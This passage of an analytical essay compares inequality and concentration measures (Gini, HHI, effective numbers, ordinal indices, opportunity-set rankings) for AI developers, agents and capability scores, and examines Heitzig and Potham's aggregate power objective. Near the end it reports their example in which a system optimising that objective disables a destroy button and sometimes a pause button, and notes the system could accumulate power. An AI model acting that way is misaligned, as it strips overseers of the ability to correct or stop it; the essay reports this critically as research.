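The conflict disappears if we count the ten newcomers from the beginning, with zero chips each. The Gini coefficient then starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.73, because chips have moved from large holders to companies that had none. The HHI still starts at 5,000, since a share of zero adds nothing to it. The apparent rise in inequality came only from adding companies to the list. Similarly, a reported rise in inequality among AI developers may mean only that there are more small developers.

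The merger instead lowers the Gini coefficient, because it replaces ten small holders with one medium-sized one. This happens even though nobody outside the merger has gained a chip and there are nine fewer independent companies. All the effective numbers also fall, which correctly indicates higher concentration.

### Matching the index to the worry

For domination, the size of the largest actors matters most, so a top share or an effective number with a high q is the natural choice. The HHI can be lower for a group with a majority holder than for a group without one. Suppose two bodies decide by simple majority. In the first, five companies hold 52%, 12%, 12%, 12% and 12% of the votes. In the second, three companies hold 40%, 40% and 20%. The HHI is 3,280 for the first and 3,600 for the second, even though one company in the first can decide everything alone. An effective number with q =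 3 ranks the first as more concentrated. A large share still isn't proof of domination. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is an unreliable measure of market power, partly because it can rise when efficient firms win customers.

Measuring exclusion requires an inequality index that covers everyone who might have had a share, including those who have little or nothing. If another 96 companies in the one-giant market want chips and have none, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.41 for the four owners to 0.98 for all hundred companies, while the HHI stays at 4,213. The measurer's choice of whom to include can affect the result more than the choice of formula. With ε of 1 or more, the Atkinson index reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as a single actor has nothing, so it can't distinguish one excluded company from 96.

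If the worry is the loss of rivals, the index should rise when independent companies merge or leave, which rules out the Gini coefficient. How much weight to give small rivals depends on why they matter. When the ten fringe companies merge, the effective number falls by 21% with q = 1 but by only 2% with q = 2. A customer who wants an alternative if a supplier cuts off access may care about all ten, so a low q suits that concern. If only a company with thousands of chips could train a competing model, the tiny ones offer little protection, and the HHI is more suitable.

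A field can also split into two camps while both inequality and concentration fall. If ten companies hold 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 chips, and this changes so that five hold 3,000 each and five hold 8,000 each, the total stays the same, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.30 to 0.23 and the HHI falls from 1,273 to 1,207. But there are now two groups of identical companies, with none in between. *Economic Inequality* explains a polarisation index that Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed for such cases. It adds up the gaps between actors, as the Gini coefficient does, but gives each gap more weight the more actors share the same position. In this example it rises from 0.06 to 0.23. No index that obeys the transfer principle could rise here, because transfers from larger to smaller companies are enough to produce the change.

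## Ordinal and cardinal scales

The Gini coefficient and the HHI compare scores as ratios, which makes sense for chips but may not for counts of outcomes. The standard theory of inequality assumes a quantity with a known numerical scale, as *Inequality with Ordinal Data* (Cowell and Flachaire, 2017) notes, but measures of AI capability often lack such a scale.

### Which statements survive a change of scale

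In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters, so the labels 1, 2, 3 can become 1, 4, 9. On an interval scale, differences matter too, so only the unit and the zero point can change, as when Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has a fixed zero, so only the unit can change, as when dollars become euros. Interval and ratio scales are both called cardinal. A statement is meaningful on a scale if it remains true after every change the scale allows.

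On an ordinal scale, even a comparison of averages can depend on the values assigned to the categories. *Measuring welfare, inequality and poverty with ordinal variables* (Silber and Yalonetzky, 2021) gives an example with three categories. In one group, 40% are in the lowest category, 20% in the middle and 40% in the highest. In another group, the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%. If the categories have the values 1, 2 and 3, both groups average 2. With the values 1, 4 and 9, which preserve the order, the first group averages 4.8 and the second 4.4.

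The Gini coefficient divides the gaps between actors' values by the average value. Changing the unit multiplies both by the same number, which cancels out, but moving the zero point changes only the average. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius have a Gini coefficient of 0.17, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 50 and 68 degrees, have a coefficient of 0.08. The HHI has the same problem because it uses shares of a total, which are meaningless when the zero point is arbitrary. The warmer temperature makes up 67% of the total in Celsius and 58% in Fahrenheit.

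### The four agents on three scales

The agents with 2, 4, 16 and 1,024 outcomes can be scored by number of outcomes, by empowerment in bits, or by k/(k + 1), the average value of the best of k options with random rewards.

| Scale | Scores | Gini | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 2, 4, 16, 1,024 | 0.74 | 9,586 | 1.04 |
| Bits | 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.43 | 4,187 | 2.39 |
| k/(k + 1) | 0.67, 0.80, 0.94, 0.999 | 0.08 | 2,557 | 3.91 |

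The count of outcomes gives one agent nearly everything, while k/(k + 1) makes the four agents almost equal, with an HHI close to 2,500, the minimum for four actors. All three scales rank the agents in the same order, so the order doesn't help to choose between the scales.

The scale can also reverse a comparison. Suppose one pair of agents can reach 64 and 1,024 outcomes, and another pair 2 and 8.

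| Scale | Gini for 64 and 1,024 | Gini for 2 and 8 | More unequal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.44 | 0.30 | 64 and 1,024 |
| Bits | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2 and 8 |
| k/(k + 1) | 0.004 | 0.07 | 2 and 8 |

The larger agent in the first pair has 16 times as many outcomes as the smaller one, but only 10 bits to 6. In the second pair, the larger agent has 4 times as many outcomes and 3 bits to 1. The first pair is therefore more unequal in outcomes but less unequal in bits. The Lorenz curves of two pairs can't cross, so every index that satisfies the four axioms of inequality ranks the pairs the same way on a given scale. Switching to another such index wouldn't remove the reversal.

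The k/(k + 1) scale also lacks a natural zero. If every reward rises by 10, the agents make the same choices, but the Gini coefficient falls from 0.08 to 0.007. If we instead subtract 0.5, the score of an agent with no choice, from each original score, the coefficient is 0.20. Scores based on rewards therefore form only an interval scale unless something fixes the zero. Bits have a natural zero because an agent that can't affect anything has 0 bits, and replacing base-2 logarithms with natural ones only changes the unit.

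### The scales of AI measures

Computing power, revenue and spending are measured on ratio scales. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, while the figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000. That is 9.6 times the median, up from about 7.6 times in September, and these ratios would be the same in euros. A Gini coefficient calculated from every researcher's figure would measure how unevenly they use agents, though how much they use agents may differ from how much they achieve with them.

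Time horizons are harder to classify. METR, which evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model would complete half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

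Horizons form a ratio scale of human working time, so an error that multiplies all of them by the same factor leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would matter a great deal when estimating what a model can do, but not when comparing models if it affected them all equally. An error that affects models unequally can change the coefficient. In March, METR (2026) described the correction of one such error, a modelling mistake that had lengthened the horizons of recent models by more than those of earlier ones.

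An HHI of time horizons would make little sense even with perfect data, because the index also assumes that amounts add up when actors merge. METR points out that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is not a 1,000-hour task. By the same reasoning, two companies whose models each have a 10-hour horizon don't get a 20-hour horizon by merging.

Power is also unlikely to be proportional to the horizon. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if a model needs half as many human interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take more labour to fix. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that if capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which raised the horizon from about 5 hours to about 12, would be a bigger advance than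 all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis finds this implausible and suspects that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder, in which case the logarithm of the horizon would be a closer measure of capability.

But taking logarithms removes the natural zero, so the Gini coefficient then depends on the unit. Horizons of 2 and 16 hours have base-2 logarithms of 1 and 4, which give a Gini coefficient of 0.30. In minutes, the logarithms are 6.9 and 9.9, and the coefficient is 0.09. The difference between the logarithms doesn't depend on the unit, and is 3 in both cases.

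Elo-type ratings, such as those used in chess, also form an interval scale. The difference between two ratings gives the odds of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Ratings of 1,200 and 1,600 have a Gini coefficient of 0.07, which falls to 0.04 if both ratings rise by 1,000, although the predicted odds stay the same. Lewis explains that ratings can be converted into strengths on a ratio scale, where doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against any opponent. Players rated 1,200 and 1,600 then have strengths of 1 and 10, with a Gini coefficient of 0.41. This measures inequality in winning odds, but a model that beats another at coding contests with odds of 1,000 to one need not be 1,000 times better at coding.

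The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, chosen to fit this curve as well as possible:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If α = 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty should score 27%, a model at that difficulty 50%, and a model two units above it 88%. The scale's unit and zero are conventions. Lewis recalls that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the original version of the scale and 150 on the current one. A Gini coefficient of ECI scores is therefore meaningless, but one can still ask whether the gap between two developers is widening. Even comparing gaps requires assuming that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, Lewis argues, the scores give only the order of the models.

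Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. By this rule, two models scoring 150 and 160 would differ fourfold in horizon. Their Gini coefficient would be 0.02 on the index and 0.30 on the implied horizons, so the index can make them look almost equal.

A percentage score measures the share of tasks completed on a ratio scale, but it measures ability on an ordinal scale at best. The Gini coefficient for scores of 98% and 99% is 0.003, but for the corresponding failure rates of 2% and 1% it is 0.17. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which doubles the success rate but reduces the failure rate by only 30%.

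Floors and ceilings in a scale hide differences between models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. If the only score is whether a model meets the standard, all six tie at zero and the Gini coefficient is undefined. Time horizons had a ceiling too. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite METR was using in spring 2026 took 16 hours or more. Recording every model above that level as "16 hours" would have made the leaders look equal.

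| Measure | Scale | What one can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, revenue, spending | Ratio | Shares, Gini coefficient, HHI |
| METR's time horizon | Ratio, in human time | Ratios and a Gini coefficient of hours |
| Elo-type rating | Interval | Gaps between ratings, and odds of winning |
| ECI | Interval, if its curves are right | Gaps, and whether they grow |
| Percentage score, as a measure of ability | Ordinal | Order, unless models tie at the floor or ceiling |
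| Ranking | Ordinal | Order, median and percentiles |

Treating ranks as amounts is the worst option. Four agents without ties always have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the Gini coefficient of their ranks is always 0.25, regardless of the real gaps between them.

### What order alone can settle

Some methods compare inequality without assigning amounts to the levels of an ordinal scale. Suppose a regulator looks at ten companies in each of three regions and rates each company's best AI agent.

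| Region | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| South | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| East | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The shares in North and South match Silber and Yalonetzky's two groups, whose averages depended on the numbering. The median company is at the medium level in all three regions, whatever numbers the levels have. Allison and Foster proposed in 2004 to define inequality as spread around this median. Abul Naga and Yalcin explain in *Inequality Measurement for Ordered Response Health Data* (2007) that one distribution is more unequal than another if a series of moves away from the median turns the second into the first without changing the median.

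Moving two of South's medium companies down to low and two up to high produces North, so North is more unequal than South. Producing East from South takes two moves from low to medium, towards the median, and two from medium to high, away from it, so Allison and Foster's method doesn't rank South and East. The method also can't compare regions with different medians.

Cowell and Flachaire instead give each company a status, which is the share of companies at or below its own level. In South, the statuses are 0.2 at the low level, 0.8 at the medium level and 1 at the high level. One of their indices is:

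I = −(average of ln(status))

The index is zero when all companies are at the same level, because each then has a status of 1. Status can also be defined as the share of companies at or above a company's level. The next table adds West, where most companies are at the lowest level.

| Region | Low | Medium | High | Index, at or below | Index, at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
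| South | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| East | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| West | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Cowell and Flachaire propose a family of such indices, which can disagree. *Inequality Comparisons with Ordinal Data* (Jenkins 2019) provides a test for when they all agree. Each region's companies are sorted from lowest to highest status, and a curve plots the running total of status divided by the number of companies. If one region's curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first region is more equal on every index in the family. By this test, East is more equal than South, a pair that Allison and Foster's median method could not rank. The curves for North and South cross, so the test cannot rank them, although the median method can.

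The direction of counting affects comparisons of power. West is more equal than South if a company's status is the share of companies at or below its level, but less equal if status is the share at or above it. Counting from above seems better if the worry is that a few companies are far ahead of the rest, because it gives the lowest statuses to companies that few others match.

The two methods also treat extremes differently. Inequality around the median is highest when half of the companies are at the bottom level and half at the top. Jenkins calculates that the status index is then 0.35, compared with 0.50 when companies are evenly spread over three levels and 0.81 over ten. Grading companies on a finer scale can therefore raise the index even if the companies don't change.

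### Leaving comparisons open or assuming a scale

Jenkins compared life satisfaction in six countries, which makes 15 pairs. Allison and Foster's method ranked one pair, and the status method ranked eight. An index would rank every pair, but different indices could give different rankings.

Ranking the four agents leaves out how far apart they are, which is most of what matters here. The status index is 0.59 for agents with 2, 4, 16 and 1,024 outcomes, and also for agents with 2, 3, 4 and 5. It also gives the same value to the pair 64 and 1,024 as to the pair 2 and 8. If we know that one agent has 64 times as many outcomes as the next, we have good reason to want a measure that uses this information.

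Silber and Yalonetzky reply that any choice of numbers for ordered categories is arbitrary, though they concede that requiring a result to hold for every scale that preserves the order is very demanding. The choice affects results in practice. *Ordinal and Cardinal Measures of Health Inequality* reports that rankings differed considerably between ordinal and cardinal indices but changed little with the ethical weight given to different parts of the distribution.

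Comparing inequality using option counts requires a defensible assumption about how power changes when an agent's options double. If each doubling multiplies power by the same factor, agents with 64 and 1,024 options are more unequal than agents with 2 and 8, however small the factor. If each doubling adds the same amount, starting from zero for an agent with one outcome, the ranking reverses. Heitzig and Potham's axiom that power in unrelated situations adds up favours the second assumption, since agents with four and ten switches have 14 bits together, whereas their numbers of outcomes multiply to 16,384. But someone worried about the number of different attacks an agent could carry out may think that 1,024 options are 64 times as bad as 16.

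Some comparisons don't require settling this. The pair 2 and 1,024 is more unequal than the pair 16 and 64 on any scale whose scores are positive and rise with the number of outcomes, because its weaker agent has fewer outcomes than either agent in the other pair and its stronger agent has more.

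## Inequality between whole sets of options

The Gini coefficient and the HHI need a single score for each actor, and that score doesn't show which options the actor has. Suppose one agent can read files and send email, while another can read files and move money. Both have two options, so a count makes them equal, although only the second can move money. In the 1990s, economists studying equality of opportunity tried to compare the sets themselves, using their existing methods for income.

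Those methods rely on features of money that options lack. Dollars are interchangeable, but permission to read files is no substitute for permission to move money. Two people can't own the same dollar, whereas two agents can have the same option, so their sets of options may overlap. Some options are scarce, like the last seat on a flight, but an operator can let a second agent read files without stopping the first.

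### Two agents and three options

Suppose agent A has option a and agent B has options b and c, written ({a}, {b, c}). Transferring b from B to A could mean at least three things.

| What happens to b | Result | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| B loses it and A gains it | ({a, b}, {c}) | 2 and 1 |
| A gains it and B keeps it | ({a, b}, {b, c}) | 2 and 2 |
| B loses it and A gains nothing | ({a}, {c}) | 1 and 1 |

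*The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality* (Ok and Kranich, 1995) defines an equalising transfer as copying an option from one agent to another. It uses copying because moving an agent's one extra option, as one would move a dollar, only changes which agent is ahead, and removing it makes the numbers equal but helps nobody. The agent with the lower-ranked set gains an option that the other agent has and keeps, as long as this doesn't reverse their ranking. If the two sets rank equally but differ, each agent gains one of the other's options. This second kind of transfer turns ({a, b}, {b, c}) into full equality, where both agents have all three options.

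This definition requires a way to decide which set ranks lower, and different rankings lead to different transfers. Suppose a is better than b and c, which are equally good. If only the best option counts, A ranks higher before the transfer, so the transfer should go to B.

Now suppose the number of options counts first and the best option breaks ties. B is ahead, with two options to one. But if A gains either b or c, both agents have two options and A has the best one, so A moves ahead and the transfer is not allowed. No sequence of transfers can lead to full equality, even though the two agents could share all three options. Ok and Kranich call this "a very troubling observation" for any theory of unequal opportunity.

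### The difference in size

Laurence Kranich took the simplest approach in *Equitable opportunities* (1996). For two agents with finite sets, Kranich gave axioms for the rule that inequality is the difference between the numbers of options. Four conditions are enough to derive it:

1. Anonymity. If the agents swap sets, inequality stays the same.
2. Common expansion. Giving both agents a new option that neither had leaves inequality unchanged.
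3. Assimilation. Replacing one option in each set with a new option that both agents share leaves inequality unchanged.
4. Monotonicity. If one agent has everything the other has and then gains another option, inequality rises.

In the example ({a}, {b, c}), replacing a and b with a shared option d gives ({d}, {c, d}), which is just as unequal by Assimilation. By Common expansion, removing d from both sets does not change the inequality either, and it leaves A with no options and B with only c. Repeating these steps cancels options in pairs for sets of any size, until only the larger set's surplus remains. By Assimilation, it doesn't matter which options are in the surplus, and Monotonicity implies that a larger surplus is more unequal.

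Under this rule, agents with 2 and 4 outcomes are exactly as unequal as agents with 1,022 and 1,024. Anyone who thinks ratios matter will reject Common expansion. Assimilation is harder to accept as a condition on power, because it lets the measurer replace "send email" and "move money" with one shared option and report no change in inequality.

*Equitable opportunities* also covers larger groups, for which it characterises rules that take a weighted sum. Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester (2011), in *Ranking Opportunity Profiles through Dependent Evaluation of Policies*, set out the general form for three agents:

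score = smallest number + v × middle number + w × largest number

With v = 0 and w = −1, the score is the smallest number of outcomes minus the largest, which is one of Kranich's rules. A group of three agents with 2, 4 and 16 outcomes scores −14. If both weights are zero, only the smallest set counts and the group scores 2, so a gain for the worst-off agent raises the score even if the others gain far more.

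*Equitable Opportunities in Economic Environments* (Kranich, 1995) gives conditions under which a numerical function can describe how far one agent is ahead of another when outcomes vary continuously, as a thermostat's settings do.

### Why the size of the set is hard to escape

Ok (1997), in *On opportunity inequality measurement*, showed that the transfer principle essentially cannot be extended to sets of options unless the sets are ranked by size alone. As Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester restate the theorem, counting options is the only complete ranking (one that compares every pair of sets) compatible with both the transfer principle and some other basic properties of equality. A complete ranking by quality or variety, which would seem better than a count, therefore violates at least one of these conditions.

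Part of the difficulty is that options can't be divided the way money can. If A has $2 less than B, a transfer of $1 makes them equal. But suppose A has one option worth 10 and B has two worth 6 each, so B leads by 12 to 10. Copying either of B's options to A raises A's total to 16 and puts A ahead. If every option counted as one instead, copying an option from B to A could close the gap but never reverse it.

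Despite the theorem, an analyst can still score each set by value and calculate a Gini coefficient from the scores. That coefficient obeys the transfer principle for scores, but it may be impossible to make such a transfer by giving anyone an option. The theorem also isn't evidence that the size of a set is a good measure of power. Ok and Kranich chose to count options because counting is simple, and they regard the fact that it ignores preferences as its main shortcoming.

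### A counterpart to the Lorenz curve

Ok and Kranich then asked how much of the theory of income inequality survives if sets rank by size. They assumed that there are only two agents and that every option is desirable to some degree. For two distributions X and Y, they proved that three statements are equivalent:

- X dominates Y in the sense of a Lorenz ordering for sets.
- A finite number of equalising transfers can turn Y into X.
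- Every welfare function that is averse to inequality ranks X at least as high as Y.

X dominates Y only if both distributions contain the same options overall. In addition, either the smaller set must have grown while the larger one stayed the same, or the two sets must have become equal in size without either agent losing anything. This theorem is the main result of the journal version (Ok and Kranich, 1998).

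The ordering leaves many pairs unranked, and it sometimes disagrees with Kranich's rule:

| First distribution | Second distribution | More equal by difference in size | More equal by Lorenz ordering for sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ({a}, {a, b, c}) | ({a, b}, {b, c}) | Second | Not ranked |
| ({a, b}, {b, c}) | ({a, b, c}, {a, b, c}) | Tie | Second |
| ({a}, {a}) | ({a, b}, {a, b}) | Tie | Not ranked |
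| ({a}, {a, b}) | ({a}, {a, b, c}) | First | Not ranked |

In the top row, the option counts change from 1 and 3 to 2 and 2. With incomes this would clearly reduce inequality, but here B has to lose option a, and copying can't remove an option. In the next row, Kranich's rule is satisfied once the agents have the same number of options, whereas the Lorenz ordering also ranks a distribution as more equal when they have the same options.

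The bottom row is unranked because the second distribution includes an option that the first doesn't. Economists comparing incomes of (1, 10) and (1, 15) would rescale both to the same total. Ok and Kranich saw no way to do this for sets, because a set of permissions can't be multiplied by 1.5. They instead settled the last two rows by adding axioms under which all perfectly equal distributions tie and inequality rises when the better-off agent pulls further ahead.

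If a company lets a junior agent use some of a senior agent's tools and the senior agent keeps them all, inequality falls. If the company instead moves a tool from the senior agent to the junior one, the basic ordering usually doesn't rank the situations before and after the move.

### Minimum standards and shared options

Weymark's *Generalized Gini Indices of Equality of Opportunity* (2001) introduced another version of the transfer principle for sets and derived a class of generalised Gini orderings from it. A generalised Gini index sorts the actors from lowest to highest and gives each position its own weight. It ranks every pair of distributions, but someone has to choose the weights.

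Savaglio and Vannucci (2007), in *Filtral preorders and opportunity inequality*, avoid the restriction to size by giving up complete rankings. They set a minimum standard and treat any set below it as no better than having no options. Above the minimum, one set outranks another only if it contains every option in the other. This lets them reproduce some of the classic results on income inequality.

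A Lorenz curve starts from the worst-off actor, and a ranking that leaves some option sets uncompared may not determine who that is. *A Characterization of Height-Based Extensions of Principal Filtral Opportunity Rankings* (Vannucci, 2013) makes all sets comparable by giving each one a score. The score is 0 if the set lacks any required option, and otherwise 1 plus the number of options it has beyond the required ones.

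Suppose the minimum is being able to read files and send email. An agent with 1,000 other options that can't send email scores 0, while an agent with only the two required options scores 1. If the minimum is empty, the ranking matches a simple count. For options above the minimum, the score has the usual problems with duplicates and redescription, but it lets a measurer treat some options as essential. Vannucci suggests that the minimum could be set by combining the judgements of experts or the people affected.

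Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester also describe rules based on how many agents share each option. Three agents that all have {a, b} share two options, while three agents that have {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f} share none, although each still has two. Such a rule would also distinguish the agent that can move money from the one that can send email.

### Adding up people's power

Heitzig and Potham return to one score per person, and combine many people's scores into a single objective for an AI system. If I is a person's power in bits, Heitzig and Potham define aggregate power as:

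P = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × I)

The number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure penalizes inequality. When ξ = 1, a person who can reliably choose among k goals contributes 1/k to the sum. People with few options therefore account for most of the sum, and P falls as the sum rises.

Each part of the formula comes from an axiom. Aggregate power depends only on how much power each person has, not on who they are, and it rises smoothly whenever anyone gains power. A person whose power is the same in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher. Together, these conditions mean that the measure adds up some function f of each person's power and then rescales the total.

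Heitzig and Potham next require that adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, so f must approach zero as power grows. They also require, as with individual power, that delaying every goal equally leaves rankings unchanged. Such a delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, and only linear and exponential functions preserve rankings under that change. The transfer principle then leaves only f(I) = −2^(−ξI), apart from a constant factor. Finally, one person's power in unrelated situations must again add up, which is why the formula includes a logarithm.

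With ξ = 1, if one person has 1 bit and another has 9, P = −log₂(1/2 + 1/512), or about 1. If both have 5 bits, P = −log₂(1/32 + 1/32) = 4.

| Two people's power (bits) | Average | P, ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 4.00 |
| 3 and 7 | 5 | 2.91 |
| 1 and 9 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 1 and 20 | 10.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

P combines how much power people have with how evenly they share it, so it is not an index of inequality. For example, it gives nearly the same score to a pair with 1 and 20 bits as to a pair with 2 bits each.

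P also depends on the size of the population. If n people have 5 bits each, P is 5 − log₂ n, so every newcomer with limited power lowers it. A growing town would appear to lose power even if none of its residents did. Heitzig and Potham expect applying the measure on a very large scale to raise questions of population ethics.

### Protecting the last bit

Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person falls from 1 bit, a choice between two goals, to 0, no gain to k others who start with 1 bit each can make up for it, as long as:

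k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, this protects a person from having their loss outweighed by one other person's gains. Two people with 1 bit each contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 to the sum. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so P must fall however much the other gains. But if three people start with 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5, and it falls below 1.5 if one drops to 0 bits while the other two rise above 2 bits. P would therefore rise when one person loses their last choice and two others end up with more than four options each.

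A higher ξ gives a person's last bit of power stronger protection. Gains to 3 others can't make up for its loss if ξ = 2, and gains to 1,023 others can't if ξ = 10. To protect it against gains to 8 billion others who each start with 1 bit, ξ would have to be about 33. The protection is also stronger if the others start with more power, because their gains can add less to the total. At ξ = 1, more than 16 people who already have 5 bits each would have to gain power to make up for the loss.

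Heitzig and Potham concede that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights. They say their main worry is disempowerment and that they don't want the most powerful people to have much weight. In the 2025 version, they also wrote that they didn't want the AI system to concentrate power in the hands of a few.

### What happens at the top

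P penalizes concentration when a powerful person takes one bit from someone weaker, but it rises when a powerful person gains and nobody else loses. Suppose ten people have 5 bits each, so P = 1.68. If one of them rises to 50 bits, P increases to 1.83, even though that person can now choose among about a million billion goals and the others among only 32.

A powerful person's ability to harm others lowers their scores only if the model of the world predicts the harm. If that person could take away the others' options but the model predicts that this won't happen, their scores stay the same, even though they now have their options only with that person's permission. A defender could argue that power at the top matters only if it harms others, and that any harm would lower their scores, but this argument fails in such a case. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate how people can influence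 one another's power.

Using this measure can even lead an AI system to concentrate power. Heitzig and Potham note that a system dividing resources between two people would usually split them equally, but not if the returns to scale are steep enough. Suppose ten chips would give either person 10 bits of power, but five would give none. An equal split leaves both people with 0 bits and P = −1. The system would instead give all ten chips to one person, which raises P to almost 0.

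P also leaves out the AI system's own power, because the sum includes only people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a system could gain more power than the people it helps. For example, it might do research and share all its findings, but only the system might be able to understand and use some of them. They call it debatable whether this is a problem if people gain power too, and they are similarly unsure about greater inequality between people and AI systems.

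The objective can also give a system reason to limit people's control over it. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the system can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. In most versions, it disables the destroy button because destruction would permanently end the help it gives. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press a button or depends too heavily on the system. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan for the chance that it will fail or become corrupted, which would discourage it from making people dependent on it.

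These are reasons to report the power of the strongest actors separately. The next table uses ten people and an AI system that starts with 10 bits.

| Situation | P, ξ = 1 | Most powerful person (bits) | AI system (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 5 bits | 1.68 | 5 | 10 |
| One person falls to 1 bit | 0.36 | 5 | 10 |
| One person rises to 50 bits | 1.83 | 50 | 10 |
| The AI system rises to 60 bits | 1.68 | 5 | 60 |

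P reflects the fall at the bottom, which a measure of the top would miss, but only the other two columns show the gains at the top as a danger. Heitzig and Potham say that P allows one to reason about the balance of power between humanity and AI, but such a comparison also requires a score for the AI system. Adding the system to the sum as an eleventh member would not help, because with 60 bits it would contribute less than a billionth of a billionth, and P would stay at 1.68.

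## Deciding who counts as one actor

Suppose four operators run 1,000 copies of one AI model, with 400, 300, 200 and 100 copies each. The HHI is 10 if each copy counts as an actor, 3,000 if each operator does, and 10,000 if only the model's developer does.

### Copies that behave alike

A thousand copies that always make the same choice are in effect one decision maker. If they agree only some of the time, statisticians can estimate how many independent decision makers they amount to. When n decision makers have a correlation of ρ (rho) with one another:

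effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

This number measures independence, whereas the effective number derived from the HHI measures how evenly a total is shared. The result cannot exceed 1/ρ, so adding copies eventually makes little difference. With ρ = 0.5, ten copies count as about 1.8, and a thousand count as 1,000/500.5, or about two.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives that the average of n correlated votes has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where v is the variance of one vote and ρ is the correlation between any two votes. The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula for the effective number of independent votes.

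The derivation assumes that all votes are equally likely to be wrong and that every pair has the same correlation. It also covers only the average vote, which may not show how often all the agents are wrong together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time and every pair is uncorrelated. The formula then gives a count of three independent agents. If they really are independent, all three are wrong one time in eight. But if either exactly one agent or all three are wrong each time, and these four cases are equally likely, every pair is still uncorrelated and all three are wrong one time in four.

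Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers. In a set of mathematics problems, 5.2% of the questions defeated every model, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted that 2.3% would.

ρ can be high for copies. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven small open-weight models judge each answer ten times. On the main set of questions, repeated judgements had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. These copies all saw the same question and instructions. Copies that work for four operators see different documents and pursue different tasks, so they may act more independently until a situation exposes a flaw they share.

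### How alike different models are

Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested older models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 combinations of model and prompt on product descriptions.

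| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Six leading and five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Counting developers instead of models would correct for only part of this. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and still 0.34 across families. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, even when they come from different companies. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had been guessing.

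The measured correlation also depends on the questions. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the scores of 13 AI judges had a correlation of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, whose reference labels came from GPT-4. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 within a group of weaker performers.

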